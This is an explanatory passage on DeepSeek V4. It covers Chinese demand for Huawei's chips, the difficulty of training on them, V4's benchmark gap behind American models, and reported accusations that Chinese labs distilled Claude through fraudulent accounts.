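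Orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent pushed up the price of Huawei's 950PR chip by 20% in a few weeks, before Huawei had begun mass production, The Information reported. This demand goes further than the divided market that Zhao's podcast had expected, because the buyers are large commercial companies that want to resell a leading model, rather than state bodies with special security needs.

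When DeepSeek launched V4, it warned that it could serve the model only at limited volume until Huawei shipped large numbers of its "supernodes", machines that link many chips together, in the second half of the year. Fortune reported that DeepSeek expected to lower V4-Pro's price as Huawei's production grew. Instead, DeepSeek raised the price in August. Either Huawei's chips hadn't arrived in large enough numbers by then, or demand had grown faster than production.

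Training on Huawei's chips proved harder than running models on them. When a model answers users, separate groups of chips can each run a copy of it, so one group can fail without stopping the others. In training, thousands of chips must exchange results continually for weeks, and a fault in one can interrupt all of them. Zhou Xinyu of the Chinese outlet 36Kr, in a report translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, attributed V4's late arrival partly to moving DeepSeek's training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Zhou also reported that DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025. Before V4's release, SemiAnalysis had written that Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model and that DeepSeek still generated most of its tokens on Western hardware. V4's training probably still relied on Nvidia's chips.

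Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* gives a more optimistic picture of Chinese hardware. It reports that companies in China had begun to run strong open models on chips from Huawei and Cambricon, that some had started training models on domestic chips, and that Chinese chip development sped up as US export controls tightened. Zhao's judgment that Nvidia's moat was intact therefore still looked sound for training in spring 2026, but less so for running models, where Chinese companies now had an alternative they were willing to pay more for.

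### How far behind V4 was

Trivium China's *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026) found that V4 clearly lagged behind the leading American models and might not even beat the best Chinese ones. DeepSeek's own claims were also fairly modest. According to China AI Dispatch, the company rated V4 above Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to Claude Opus 4.6 with its reasoning switched off, but did not claim in its release notes that V4 equaled Opus 4.7.

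Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, just under seven months before V4. Zhao's essay put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, which is consistent with DeepSeek's own comparison. R1 had been closer, matching the finished version of o1 four months after OpenAI released a preview in September 2024. These comparisons use different models and tests, so they can't establish a trend for China as a whole, but they do suggest that DeepSeek had fallen further behind since R1.

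Zhao doesn't think a gap of this size settles which country is ahead, because he measures success partly by how widely companies use AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that V4 trails its American competitors on benchmarks but may not need to outperform them to change the geopolitics of AI. The rush to order Huawei's chips is good evidence for this, because companies placed those orders before they could have known how V4 would rank.

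DeepSeek may also depend on American models. US officials and companies accuse it of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude, Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI has made a similar accusation against DeepSeek. The White House published a memo alleging "industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities, and two days later the US government told its embassies to raise the issue abroad.

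If the accusations are true, some Chinese development that looks cheap used expensive American research, and Chinese developers who relied on this method would find it easier to follow American models than to overtake them. But Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges, or roughly 1%, to DeepSeek, and most of the rest to MiniMax.
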